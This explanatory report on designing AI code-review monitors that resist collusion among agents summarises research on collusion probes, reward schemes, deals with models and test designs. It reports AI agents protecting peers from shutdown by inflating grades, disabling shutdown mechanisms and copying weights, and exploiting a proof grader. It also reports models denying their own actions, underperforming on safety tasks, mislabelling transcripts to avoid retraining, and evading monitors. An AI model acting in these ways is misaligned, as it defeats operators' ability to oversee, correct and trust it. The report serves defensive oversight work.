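Peers can retaliate against an AI instance that reports them by lowering its score or making its work harder, even though it has no job or family to threaten. Idowu and colleagues expect that colluding agents may learn to recognise agents that have reported collusion and exclude them from later deals.

| What a peer can do to a reporter | How the operator can prevent it |
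|---|---|
| Flag its work unfairly when the roles are reversed | Never let an agent review its own monitor |
| Give it poor marks | Base marks on planted cases and human checks |
| Withhold help on joint tasks | Let software assign the tasks and share out the information |
| Warn others through shared memory | Hide who reported and clear the memory |
| Accuse it falsely | Require evidence, and a deposit for any claim to a reward |

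All these forms of retaliation require a target that still exists after the report. A fresh monitor that shuts down after its verdict is therefore safe from them, unless peers can damage the record of its model and instructions, which the operator consults when deciding whether to use that combination again. For most monitors, shutting down after the verdict and having the operator control the scores offer better protection than blurred interventions.

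### Logs and replays

The operator relies less on reports if it can establish what happened by other means, mainly the log of messages, actions and memory use that Idowu and colleagues recommend. They want the response to match the strength of the evidence: closer scrutiny after a weak signal, restricted communication after an audit, and penalties only when confidence is high.

With a log of an AI monitor's input, an operator can also rerun its decision, which no court can do with a human suspect. Suppose a monitor approved a flawed change that came with a note from the coding agent. The operator restores the original input and runs the monitor 20 times, then removes the note and runs it 20 more. If the monitor approves the change 18 times with the note and 4 times without it, the note influenced the verdict. The operator then knows what to remove from the monitor's input, though not whether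 the monitor was returning a favour or merely believed a misleading claim.

Some definitions of collusion include this test. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) first defines collusion so that an agent would not have taken the harmful action without the messages it received. The paper drops this condition for its experiments because an observer can't always rerun events. An operator with complete logs can often rerun them.

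### Reading collusion from a model's activations

Rose and colleagues looked for signs of collusion in the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that learn which patterns in these numbers go with collusion, and used them to give each agent a score. They then combined the group's scores, for example by taking the highest or by comparing the top two agents with the others.

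They tested the method on their own benchmark, NARCBench. Its core is a set of 50 committee decisions in 17 fields. Four agents vote, and in half the runs two of them have privately agreed to push through the wrong option. Other tasks include sabotaged code reviews and a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and uses a code hidden in table talk to tell its partner when to bet more. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a colluding run scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

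| Test | AUROC of the best method for each model |
|---|---|
| Committee decisions in fields left out of the training | 1.00 |
| Blackjack with hidden signals | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Six other kinds of task | 0.72 to 0.93 |
| Collusion without instructions (one model) | 0.73 |

The blackjack result is impressive because reading the conversation barely helped to detect collusion. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when the researchers asked it to look for suspicious behavior. For sabotaged code reviews, the task closest to the hospital's, the best method scored at least 0.93 on three of the four models and 0.80 on the smallest.

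These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because no single way of combining the scores was best everywhere. On blackjack with the smallest model, one way of combining them reached 0.99 and another 0.40, and an operator wouldn't know beforehand which to choose. AUROC also doesn't show how well a detector performs when false alarms must be rare. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best method on Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of collusion in the six other kinds of task.

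The test without instructions is the most relevant to monitors. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds, but a fault kept them from sending enough information for the work to be checked properly. Some accepted it anyway. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, but an agent stated the collusion when justifying or reflecting on its verdict in only 2 of those. Three of the five methods did no better than chance. The researchers leave open whether the agents colluded or just judged badly.

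Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, question what the successful probes had detected. In NARCBench, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. A probe trained by the NARCBench method couldn't distinguish colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers among its honest examples could, but its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

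They also found that the timing of the test matters. NARCBench scores its committees after the vote. At that point, a rule that flags any vote for the wrong option reaches 0.99 without using the models' internals, though it detects nothing before the vote.

To find out whether probes can read the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same invitation to collude and let each one choose. A probe trained on these choices still reached 0.73 with the instruction removed. Applying the reported detection rates to the 10,000 reviews from the start of this section shows how useful the probes would be as alarms:

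| Probe | False alarm rate | Collusion caught | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues, new kinds of task | 1% | 38% | 4% |
| Mohsin and Rahman, trained with refusers | 1% | 86% | 8% |
| The same probe | 0.1% | 70% | 41% |
| Mohsin and Rahman, trained on free choices | 1% | 45% | 4% |
| The same probe | 0.1% | 24% | 19% |

None of these probes could justify a penalty on its own. Using the probe trained on free choices as a second check on monitors' reports would raise the share of reports that are true from 7% to 78%, if its errors were independent of the monitors' errors. But it would also discard more than half of the true reports. Its worst false alarms were for agents that had coordinated honestly in private.

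Mohsin and Rahman themselves note that a probe that recognises instructions can still be useful when the operator can't see those instructions, for example when someone has hidden a message to a monitor in the work it reviews. Probes need access to a model's activations, though. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone has it for an open-weight model, but a hospital that rents a closed model would need the provider to run the probes.

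### Whom these checks catch

Planted cases are the best tool against a *lenient monitor*, because they measure its leniency without requiring anyone to report it. Replaying the review without the author's remarks can show whether those remarks caused the leniency. Peer prediction is less useful, because monitors that are lenient in the same way will agree with one another.

A *reward-driven colluder* should respond to all the financial rules. Deposits make lying unprofitable, capped rewards make staging incidents unprofitable, and frequent planted cases make staying silent too risky. The support for this is mostly mathematical, and it depends on the colluder not being able to easily tell planted cases from real ones.

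A *goal-driven colluder* will accept a low score, so the operator has to remove it from the pool when it fails a planted case. Probes may eventually help identify such colluders. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into a model, with no instruction to collude in any prompt, their probe separated the altered agents from honest ones almost perfectly (0.995). But at the threshold set on the earlier tasks, it also flagged more than a fifth of the honest runs.

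A capable adversary would pass the planted cases it recognises, and it might hide from probes. A monitor reading agents' internal state caught 87% of collusion, but only 55% when the agents were told about the monitor and the colluders were told to evade it. Those agents had no training in evasion. Human checks and logs that no instance can alter are harder to evade, although people will look in the right place only if something has made them suspicious.

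## How AI agents respond to chances and rewards to report

Rewards and deposits can prevent collusion only if an AI monitor responds to points roughly as people respond to money. An AI instance that shuts down after its verdict can't spend a reward, so the reward has to change its behavior in some other way.

### What a reward is to a model

An operator can reward a monitor in four ways:

| Form of reward | How it could change behavior | When it fails |
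|---|---|---|
| Training signal | An algorithm adjusts the model after each scored review and makes high-scoring actions more likely | The model almost never reports during training, or the scores are wrong |
| Score in the prompt | The model reads that a report earns points and tries to earn them | The model ignores points, or ignores how many are on offer |
| Resources | Extra computing time, memory or tools help the instance do its task | The monitor already has all it needs |
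| Promise | The model expects to get something it values later | The model doesn't believe the promise, or values nothing the operator can give |

A training signal works even if the model has no desire for points. Suppose a monitor reports a peer's violation with probability *p*, and a report scores *r* points more than silence. In the simplest form of training by reward, the average push towards reporting is proportional to

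*r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

When a monitor reports with probability *p* = 0.5, a reward *r* for reporting produces a training push of 0.25*r* toward reporting. At *p* = 0.001, the push is about 250 times weaker, because a monitor that almost never reports almost never earns the reward. To get around this, the operator can first train the model on written examples of good reports, then reward the model's own reports once it makes them regularly.

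Offering a prize to a trained model changes only the text it reads. The response depends on the model's earlier training, so one model may pursue the prize while another ignores it. Such offers are inexpensive, though, and a hospital that rents a closed model can change them overnight. Tests of the deposit scheme for robots suggested that the amount may matter less than the formulas assume.

A trained habit of reporting can last without a reward, so training is a better remedy for a lenient monitor than rewards are. However, the habit may cover only violations that resemble the training cases. Training can also change the form of a problem without reducing it. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* tested one small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of general training. The combined rate of four ways of protecting a peer changed little (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but the rate of copying a peer's files to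 safety fell from 9.1 to 2.8, and the rate of pretending to comply when watched rose from 0.7 to 5.0.

Resources are the least promising reward for monitors. A monitor that reads one change has little use for extra computing time, and extra memory or tools would reopen the communication channels that isolating the monitors had closed.

### Reports that nobody paid for

Some AI agents report their peers without any reward. The best evidence comes from the Google DeepMind experiment in which a way of cheating spread through an official library. According to the technology site tbreak, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues ran 100 instances of Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions and different mathematical personas. The agents had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read the library,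 which stored every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect any attempt and give it no credit.

The agents honestly solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one of them found a flaw in the automated grader, which checked the form of a proof but not whether it proved the original statement. Other agents copied the method from the library, and within 27 minutes they had "solved" the remaining 34 problems with fakes. The agents fell into four groups:

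| Group | Agents | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the rule and cheated |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and protested |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Only 38 agents knew about the cheating, and 24 of them (63%) objected. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one objector audited the library and alerted three peers. Another confirmed the flaw in a private test, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board, filed a bug report and quit. Others staged a boycott or demanded that the organisers cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems.

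Nobody had promised these agents anything for reporting, but they stood to gain from it because each problem closed permanently after the first accepted proof. Every fake proof therefore took a problem away from the honest agents, and a successful complaint might have reopened it. A monitor at the hospital loses nothing when a flawed change goes live, so it lacks this motive. One agent that objected guessed that the organisers had planted the problems as a test, so its protest may be a poor guide to what it would do outside a test.

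Clark notes that some of the converts sent the organisers technical descriptions of the flaw even though they had used it themselves. Operators therefore shouldn't treat a report as proof that the reporter has behaved well.

The 24 objectors failed to stop the cheating. Their complaints went to a feedback service they believed was a direct line to the organisers, but nobody read them until the run was over. The agents also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalize a cheater. The researchers call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

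The lack of enforcement also encouraged more cheating. One agent that turned to cheating had feared losing credit, but after seeing fakes pass, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Other agents gave up on honest work because cheaters kept taking the problems they were working on.

A faster response could have limited the damage. The fakes arrived every 48 seconds on average, so if the pace was steady, stopping the run after ten minutes would have saved about 21 of the 34 problems. An operator who invites reports should have software that pauses the work as soon as a credible report arrives, and let a person judge the report afterwards.

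Paglieri and his colleagues would go further and let agents impose graduated sanctions and help set the rules, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities manage shared resources. This is riskier among monitors, which could use the power to punish as a threat, as sellers in the cartel experiments used their power to report. It seems safer to let an agent trigger a pause but leave penalties to the operator.

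The experiment also shows that copies of a model do not always choose alike. All 100 agents shared the same weights (the numbers that training sets), yet those that knew of the exploit split 24 to 14. The same kinds of groups appeared in independent runs. But the agents had seen different messages and proofs, so monitors that read identical input may agree more often.

### Evaluators that protected a peer

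The whistleblowers in DeepMind's experiment were reporting rivals. In the peer-preservation experiments by Potter and colleagues at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, models had to judge another agent's work, which is closer to what a monitor does.

Each model played a "critic" at a fictional company. In one task, it summarised a year of financial data and gave a grade from A to C. The data showed steady losses, so an honest critic had to give a C, and a C led to the other agent's shutdown. In another task, the critic marked 20 of the agent's answers, which the researchers had chosen so that an honest total would be too low for the agent to avoid retirement. Other tasks gave the critic access to the shutdown settings or to the files containing the agent's weights.

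The record of the critic's past dealings with the agent appeared in a company file, in both the file and the critic's instructions, or in a stored memory. It included a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good partner, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one.

Fortune reported results for seven models in April 2026, while *Peer Preservation in LLMs* counts eight in the study. All seven protected even bad partners to some degree, and good ones much more. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right. The most striking rates are for actions other than scoring. Gemini 3 Flash disabled a good partner's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights to another server in up to 97%. A monitor that can only return a verdict can't take either action, so these rates don't predict how often it would inflate a score.

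The replication supports the direction of the effect on scores more than its size. Critics based on five models favoured their peers, especially trusted ones, but the researchers ran each condition only 50 times. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with unchanged settings and also got different results, possibly because Google had updated the model. With more reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash protected its peers more, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protected theirs less. An operator therefore needs to measure leniency in its own system, and again after every update.

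Skeptics have questioned the study's prompts and the models' motives. The study is also weak evidence about incentives, because it didn't reward honest marking. In one scenario, the researchers told the critic model that it was being watched and would be retrained or replaced if it disobeyed, then compared it with an unwatched critic model. Some models behaved better when watched and threatened, but the comparison can't show which of the two mattered, because they changed together.

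Kimi K2.5 seems to have knowingly gone against its instructions when it protected a peer. An AI classifier read its written reasoning and judged that in 99% of those runs the model had recognised the conflict and justified its choice. Clearer instructions would probably not have helped. An operator such as the hospital could instead ask a monitor to look for faults without saying what will happen to the agent under review, since a monitor that doesn't know a low score leads to shutdown has less reason to inflate the score.

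Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. An open refusal is much less harmful than an inflated score, because the operator knows the review still needs doing and can assign it to a person.

### Joining a secret alliance

Potter's critics protected peers without being invited to conspire. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested how models respond to an invitation in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. Their agents played two four-player games, one a bluffing card game and the other about harvesting apples from a shared orchard. A player could accept a private channel or private strategic hints, and then choose a partner, who also had to agree. The offer explicitly described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players.

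Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the hints and the channel, at least 98% of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz then removed the instruction to maximise survival and points. The eight open-weight models behaved as before. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance dropped to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. A goal in the prompt therefore affects some models strongly and others not at all.

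The wording of the offer affected even the two models that had refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down every offer that called the channel unfair but accepted the same channel every time when it was described neutrally. An operator who tests monitors with offers plainly labelled as collusion will therefore underestimate how many would collude.

In the card game, a player lays cards face down and claims what they are. Only the next player may challenge the claim, which is something like making a report. Four small models played the game in full. Once two players had a private channel, their rate of challenges fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. About 74% of their messages contained a pact not to challenge each other.

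The messages are stronger evidence of collusion than the drop in challenges, because some of that drop may have been better play rather than allies giving up a reward for reporting in return for favours. A player earned 2 points for catching a false claim, lost 1 for challenging an honest one, and earned 2 for leaving an honest one alone. If a share *b* of claims is false, and ignoring the risk of elimination, challenging earns 3*b* − 1 points on average and staying quiet earns 2 − 2*b*, so challenging is better only when *b* exceeds 60%. The allies themselves bluffed about half the time. If the other players did too, the models had been challenging too often before the alliance.

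### Warnings and enforced penalties

Zeng and Rudzicz also tested whether a warning would discourage the alliance. One version of the offer raised ethical concerns, and another added that the player might lose points or face disqualification. Nine models almost never accepted the channel once the offer raised ethical concerns, so the warning had little left to prevent. It did affect the other three:

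| Accepted the private channel | Offer calls it unfair | Ethical concerns | Ethical concerns and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 81% | 42% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100% | 62% | 33% |

The warning roughly halved acceptance in these small models. It seemed to backfire with another model, Mixtral, which went from never accepting the hints to accepting them 52% of the time. The researchers did not vary the size of the penalty, so the results can't show whether a model would weigh the penalty against the gain.

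Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written ban on collusion with penalties that software enforced. In each market, two AI firms repeatedly chose how much to produce of each of two goods, and the total supply set the prices (a Cournot market). The firms could collude by taking one good each. The researchers formed six pairings from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran 90 markets under each of three regimes: no rules, a ban on collusion in the firms' prompts, and the software-enforced penalties.

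In the third setup, a program monitored public market results and moved a suspected firm from a warning to a fine and then to suspension. Each round, the firm received a notice of its status, and it could earn credits to clear its record. The researchers wanted the expected penalty to be at least as large as the gain from collusion.

Enforced penalties cut severe collusion from 50% of markets to 5.6%. Average severity, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.1 to 1.8, which is still close to the level the researchers call moderate. The written ban did not reliably help. The fines, credits and notices were applied together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each. The program detected collusion from market data, without informers, so the results are stronger evidence for enforcing penalties than for paying for reports.

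Ethical wording stopped most models from accepting an unfair tool, but a written ban didn't stop firms from dividing a market. This is possibly because the tool offer posed a single, obvious moral choice, while the firms drifted into collusion through many decisions that each looked ordinary. DeepMind's converts also abandoned a written rule after repeated temptation. A monitor that reviews one change and shuts down is in the easier position, while a long-running monitor is more like the firms. The operator of a long-running monitor shouldn't rely on a threat that the operator doesn't carry out.

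### Confessions and suspicious messages as evidence

Leniency programmes assume that colluders will confess if the terms are right. Zeng and Rudzicz came close to testing this assumption with four newer models. All four accepted the private channel when the offer was neutral and didn't mention an evaluator. The researchers then asked each model whether it had accepted, varying whether the questioner could check the record and whether the model would lose 10 points if its acceptance was proven.

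| Denied having accepted the channel | Record can be checked | Only the answer is visible, no penalty | Only the answer is visible, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 13% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 47% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models admitted using the channel whenever the questioner could check, even if they lost points for admitting it. The penalty had no consistent effect, and each figure is based on only 15 answers, so the rise from 13% to 40% is a difference of four answers. Claude Sonnet 5 admitted accepting the hints less reliably, sometimes denying it even when the record could show that it had. It also denied accepting fair tools, so its denials were not specific to collusion.

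These results suggest that an operator gets more honest answers by keeping good logs than by raising penalties. A confession is less valuable when the log already contains the same information, but it can still help the operator know where to look. Nobody offered these models immunity or a reward for confessing, so the experiment doesn't show whether either would have persuaded those that lied.

Reports about other agents raise a different problem, because agents that talk about colluding don't always do it. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on dividing up software work, allocating hospital patients and scheduling meetings. In the software task, two of the six agents had a secret channel. The researchers measured how much the pair gained relative to the others and had a language model judge all the messages.

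| Models | Messages looked more collusive | The pair gained an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o mini | Yes | Yes |
| Two versions of Kimi K2 | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini | No | Yes |

Two GPT-4.1 mini agents increased their advantage by 18.5% although the judge found little wrong with their messages. A monitor that earned points for reporting suspicious messages would have missed this pair and accused the Kimi agents, whose plans had little effect. The operator should therefore base the reward on what happened to the work. Even then, an advantage doesn't prove collusion, since a private channel may also help two agents coordinate in good faith. The results also come from only ten runs per condition.

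Nakamura and colleagues also changed the agents' goals. Pairs of Kimi K2 agents did better when told only to maximise their joint score than when also told to deceive and manipulate. In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies reliably got what they wanted, while groups of ordinary departments often failed. An operator with few reliable monitors should first use them to watch agents that control something the others need.

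### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have offered AI monitors different rewards for reporting a peer and counted how many reported. The five studies each cover only part of the question:

| Study | Role of the agents | Incentives that varied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's swarm | Competing mathematicians | None |
| Peer preservation | Evaluators | A threat in one scenario, together with observation |
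| Zeng and Rudzicz | Players in a game | The goal in the prompt, warnings and a 10-point penalty |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Co-workers | The goals in the prompt |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Competing firms | Fines, credits and suspension |

Only the evaluators acted as monitors, and they received no payment for doing so honestly. The tests of the deposit scheme included a payment for informers, but the agents in those tests controlled robots and could themselves collude.

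An operator can therefore expect some reports without offering any reward, and can expect enforced penalties to reduce collusion in some settings. It can't yet expect a monitor that ignored a reward of 7 points to respond to one of 9, even though the formula for a *reward-driven colluder* implies that it would. The formulas are still useful for spotting rules that would reward staged violations or punish honest reports, but the operator has to find out by experiment how large a reward gets a particular model to report.

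### Deals with AI systems that disclose misbehavior

Points may not motivate a *goal-driven colluder*. Under proposals from 2025 and 2026, developers would instead make credible deals with AI systems that disclose misbehavior. A developer could offer computing time for a project of the model's choice, money for a cause, or a guarantee not to delete the model's weights. In return, the model would reveal a hidden goal or a violation by a peer.

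Such a deal could appeal to a model that doubts its own plan will work. Let *V* be the value it places on success, *s* the chance of success, *P* the value of the payment and *c* the model's confidence that the developer will pay. Suppose it gets nothing if the plan fails. It then does better to accept if

*cP* > *sV*.

Suppose success is worth 1,000 to the model and the payment is worth 50:

| Chance that the plan succeeds | Value of trying | Confidence needed to accept |
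|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | More than 20% |
| 4% | 40 | More than 80% |
| 10% | 100 | No confidence is enough |

Isolation, random assignment and planted cases make collusion harder. They also lower *s*, which makes a deal more attractive, so an operator with weak defences would have to pay much more.

The main objection concerns *c*. A model sees only the text it receives, and the operator can write any text it likes. The model can't look at a bank account, go to court or wait to see whether the payment arrives. An operator that plants cases also gives its monitors good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. The operator could use one fixed phrase only for promises it will keep, publish a record of the promises it has kept, or ask an outside trustee to hold the payment. These steps may help, but an isolated monitor can't check any of them.

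Public commitments are easier to believe because outsiders can check whether a company keeps them. Fortune reports that Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models include a pledge to try to preserve the weights of models the company no longer sells, even if the company closes. But a model that already has this assurance gains nothing from a deal that offers preservation as a reward.

Some goals also leave the operator with nothing suitable to offer. If a monitor's goal is to open patients' files to anyone, money is useful to it only if it can spend the money on that goal, which the operator can't allow. A goal of never being changed is easier to satisfy, since the operator could stop using the model and store an unaltered copy. But storage won't be enough if the model also aims to keep running.

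Rewards can also produce false confessions. A harmless model might invent a hidden goal to earn the reward, or because it infers from the offer that it should have one. The operator can't easily check a claim about a goal, but can check a claim about an approved change against the code and the log. Deals are therefore more practical for getting models to disclose specific acts, including those of a peer, than intentions.

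Copies of a model complicate the bargain further, because a copy that reveals a shared goal exposes all the others. A copy that cares about the goal will weigh their losses as well as its own, so the operator would have to make an offer that appeals to the whole group.

A capable adversary is the hardest party to make a deal with, because it may think its plan is likely to succeed and treat the offer as a test. As with rewards for reports, it could also disclose something minor and continue with its main plan. An operator who makes such offers should investigate every disclosure as a lead, and should not relax its checks on a monitor, whether it disclosed something or declined.

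## Combining the measures and testing the result

An operator can investigate a disclosure only if the monitor has a way to make it and the evidence still exists afterwards. Isolation can remove the monitor's way to disclose, and memory resets can erase the evidence, so an operator who wants to use all the measures together has to adjust some of them.

### Where the measures conflict

Isolating a monitor can prevent it from reporting problems to people. A monitor whose only output is a verdict can flag a change, but it can't report that the change contained a written request for reviewers to approve it. The operator can let the monitor fill in a short form that goes to a store only people can open. The monitor gets no acknowledgement, because a reply would open a path back to it. It therefore gets no sign of whether anyone reads the reports, and in DeepMind's experiment nobody did until the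 run was over. To make sure reports keep getting through, the operator can insert one case a day that calls for a report and check that the report reaches a person.

Limiting monitors' memory destroys evidence that they need for a report. Idowu and colleagues warn that some designs scatter the evidence across so many systems that monitoring becomes too expensive. A fresh monitor may notice an odd comment in one change without knowing that the same comment appeared in 12 earlier changes, all of which passed. The operator's software can find the earlier 12 if it keeps everything the monitors read. At 200,000 tokens per change and about four characters per token, storing 1,000 changes a day takes less than a gigabyte per day.

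Anonymity makes serial false accusers hard to punish, because every false report seems to come from a newcomer. The operator's private register of pseudonyms solves that, but counting unconfirmed reports is still a slow way to find a liar. Suppose people can confirm only one in ten of an honest monitor's reports. Any one honest monitor then has a 4% chance that 30 reports in a row will go unconfirmed, and the chance that this happens to at least one of eight honest monitors is 29%. The operator should therefore use the count only to decide whose evidence to check for fabrication.

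Forfeiting a deposit does little to deter an instance that is about to shut down, so the operator has to enter the loss in a lasting record kept for the instance's model and instructions. When the developer updates the model, the new version should not inherit a good record it hasn't earned or escape a bad one. The operator can start it on probation, during which it reviews changes alongside the panel but its approval doesn't count.

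### A design for 1,000 code changes a day

Suppose a company's coding agents, all running on one developer's model, submit 1,000 changes a day. Its pool has eight monitors, two models from each of four other developers. The company could run reviews like this:

1. The software freezes a copy of the change, removes the author's name and any remarks addressed to reviewers, and runs the ordinary tests.
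2. It draws three of the four developers at random, then one of the two models from each.
3. It starts a fresh instance of each monitor, with no network, no memory and no way to run programs. Each instance sees the change, the surrounding code, the test results and the written rules. It doesn't learn who else is on the panel or what its verdict will lead to.
4. Each monitor returns "approve", "flag" or "cannot judge". It writes a score and an explanation to the store that only people can open, and can file a report about another instance there.
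5. If all three approve, the change goes live with the next hourly batch. Any other result sends it to a person.
6. The agent learns that the company accepted its change, or which fault from a fixed list it has to repair. A repaired change goes back to the same three monitors in the pool.

Drawing by developer is less likely than a simple draw from the pool to produce a panel made up entirely of colluders. If all the models from two developers collude, a simple draw of three from eight produces such a panel 7% of the time. Drawing by developer never does, because at least one place always goes to a third developer. If three developers' models collude, the risk is 25% when drawing by developer and 36% with a simple draw.

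The log stores the frozen change, the draw, everything each monitor read and wrote, the exact model version and the final human decision. Two reviewers check the flagged changes. A security officer who doesn't work on the agents reads the reports about other instances, keeps the register and prepares the planted cases.

| | Per day | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from agents | 1,000 | The example |
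| Changes with a real violation | 2 | Assumption |
| Planted violations, and changes known to be clean | 20 of each | Design choice |
| Reviews by monitors | 3,120 | Three for each of 1,040 changes |
| Clean changes that a panel flags | 59 | Assumes that each monitor wrongly flags 2%, independently |
| Real violations that a panel flags | 1.9 | Assumes that each monitor misses 25%, with a correlation of 0.3 |
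| Reports about other instances | 5 | Assumption |
| Random human checks of approved changes | 20 | Design choice |
| Human checks in total | 86 | 61 flagged changes, 5 reports, 20 random checks |
| Human working time | 16 hours | Assumes 10 minutes per change and 30 per report |

The software withdraws the 40 test changes automatically, so reviewers spend no time on them. Under these assumptions, about one real violation a week gets past all three monitors. Staffing depends mostly on the number of false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flagged 5% of clean changes instead of 2%, the working time would rise from 16 hours to about 30.

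The 20 random checks a day can't show that the design works. Even if 300 checks over 15 days find no missed violations, the company could still be missing about nine a day, more than four times as many as it assumes exist. The checks are still useful because they cover real changes, which may contain a kind of violation that nobody thought to plant.

### Four ways to test it

Planted cases measure how often monitors miss violations. The company can base them on past failures, as OpenAI did after it paused internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI found that improving results on tests drawn from real incidents also led to safer behavior in use, and it advises making the tests as long as real tasks.

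A staged invitation tests whether a monitor will join a cover-up. The software poses as a peer in a copy of the system that can't release code, and asks the monitor to let a violation through. The violation should be one the monitor reliably flags without an invitation, because otherwise an honest miss would look like acceptance. The software should sometimes pose as a copy of the monitor's own model, and often word the invitation as neutrally as the offers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted. It records separately whether the monitor approved the change and whether it reported the invitation.

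Removing one measure at a time shows which of them the result depends on:

| Measure removed | What the test system then allows |
|---|---|
| Isolation | Monitors on a panel exchange messages |
| Memory resets | Monitors keep notes from one review to the next |
| Random draw | The same three monitors review every change from one agent |
| Mixed developers | Three copies of one model form the panel |
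| Rewards | A report earns no points |

Removing one measure may change nothing if another prevents the same collusion. For example, isolation and resets may each stop monitors from returning favours, in which case the collusion would return only if both were removed. The company should therefore also test removing measures in pairs, and five measures make ten pairs. It needs about 435 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in failures from 5% to 10%, and about 2,300 of each to have the same chance of noticing a rise from 1% to 2%.

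The last test compares a monitor's verdicts on its own model's work with its verdicts on another model's. A simple comparison can mislead, because one model's violations may be harder to spot. A second monitor helps to separate the two explanations, as in this invented example:

| | Violations written by model A | Violations written by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor running on model A misses | 30% | 18% |
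| Monitor running on model B misses | 22% | 20% |

Both monitors miss more of model A's violations than model B's, so A's are probably harder to spot. But the gap is 12 percentage points for monitor A and only 2 for monitor B. This 10-point difference suggests that at least one monitor is more lenient toward its own model's work, or shares that model's blind spots.

Changing only the author's name is a weaker test. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card (its published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's scores rose by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when it was told that Claude had written the work. The same model was far less impartial when it was told that its verdict would affect training. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to label transcripts in which another Claude model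 refused an order on ethical grounds, which the rules classed as "non-compliant". When the judges read that the developer would use transcripts with this label to train the behavior out of future models, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. It gave the wrong label only 17% of the time when doing so would discourage refusals.

Under the first condition, four other Claude models gave the wrong label 62% to 83% of the time, and models from other developers did so 1% to 14% of the time. This isn't a clean measure of favouritism, because Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to judge right. A judge from another developer might give wrong labels in support of a different cause. The company should therefore vary the stated consequences as well as the author when it tests its monitors, even though the monitors aren't told the consequences in normal use.

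The same experiments support treating "cannot judge" as a flag. When the judges could decline to label a transcript, the Claude models mostly did, though several still gave the wrong label in 4% to 27% of cases. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 7%, but three quarters of its answers then contained no valid label.

Paired tests can also find what monitors overlook. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that OpenAI gave its model Astra matched coding tasks framed as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements when the tasks were framed as safety research and 16% when they were framed as capabilities work. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged most of the work sessions that first raised suspicion of underperformance. The comparison did not explain the gap, and an OpenAI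 researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

### What 300 trials can prove

Suppose a monitor refuses all 300 staged invitations to collude. If the trials are independent and its true acceptance rate is *f*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. For *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

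The limit applies to whatever the company tested, so if it spreads the 300 invitations over eight monitors, each one gets about 37, and the limit for any single monitor is nearly 8%. Testing each monitor 300 times takes 2,400 reviews, fewer than the system does in a normal day. Smaller tests can reveal a failure, but finding none is only weak evidence that the failure rate is low. Lynch and colleagues ran most of their scenarios 20 times per model, and by their method, no failures in 20 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of 16%.

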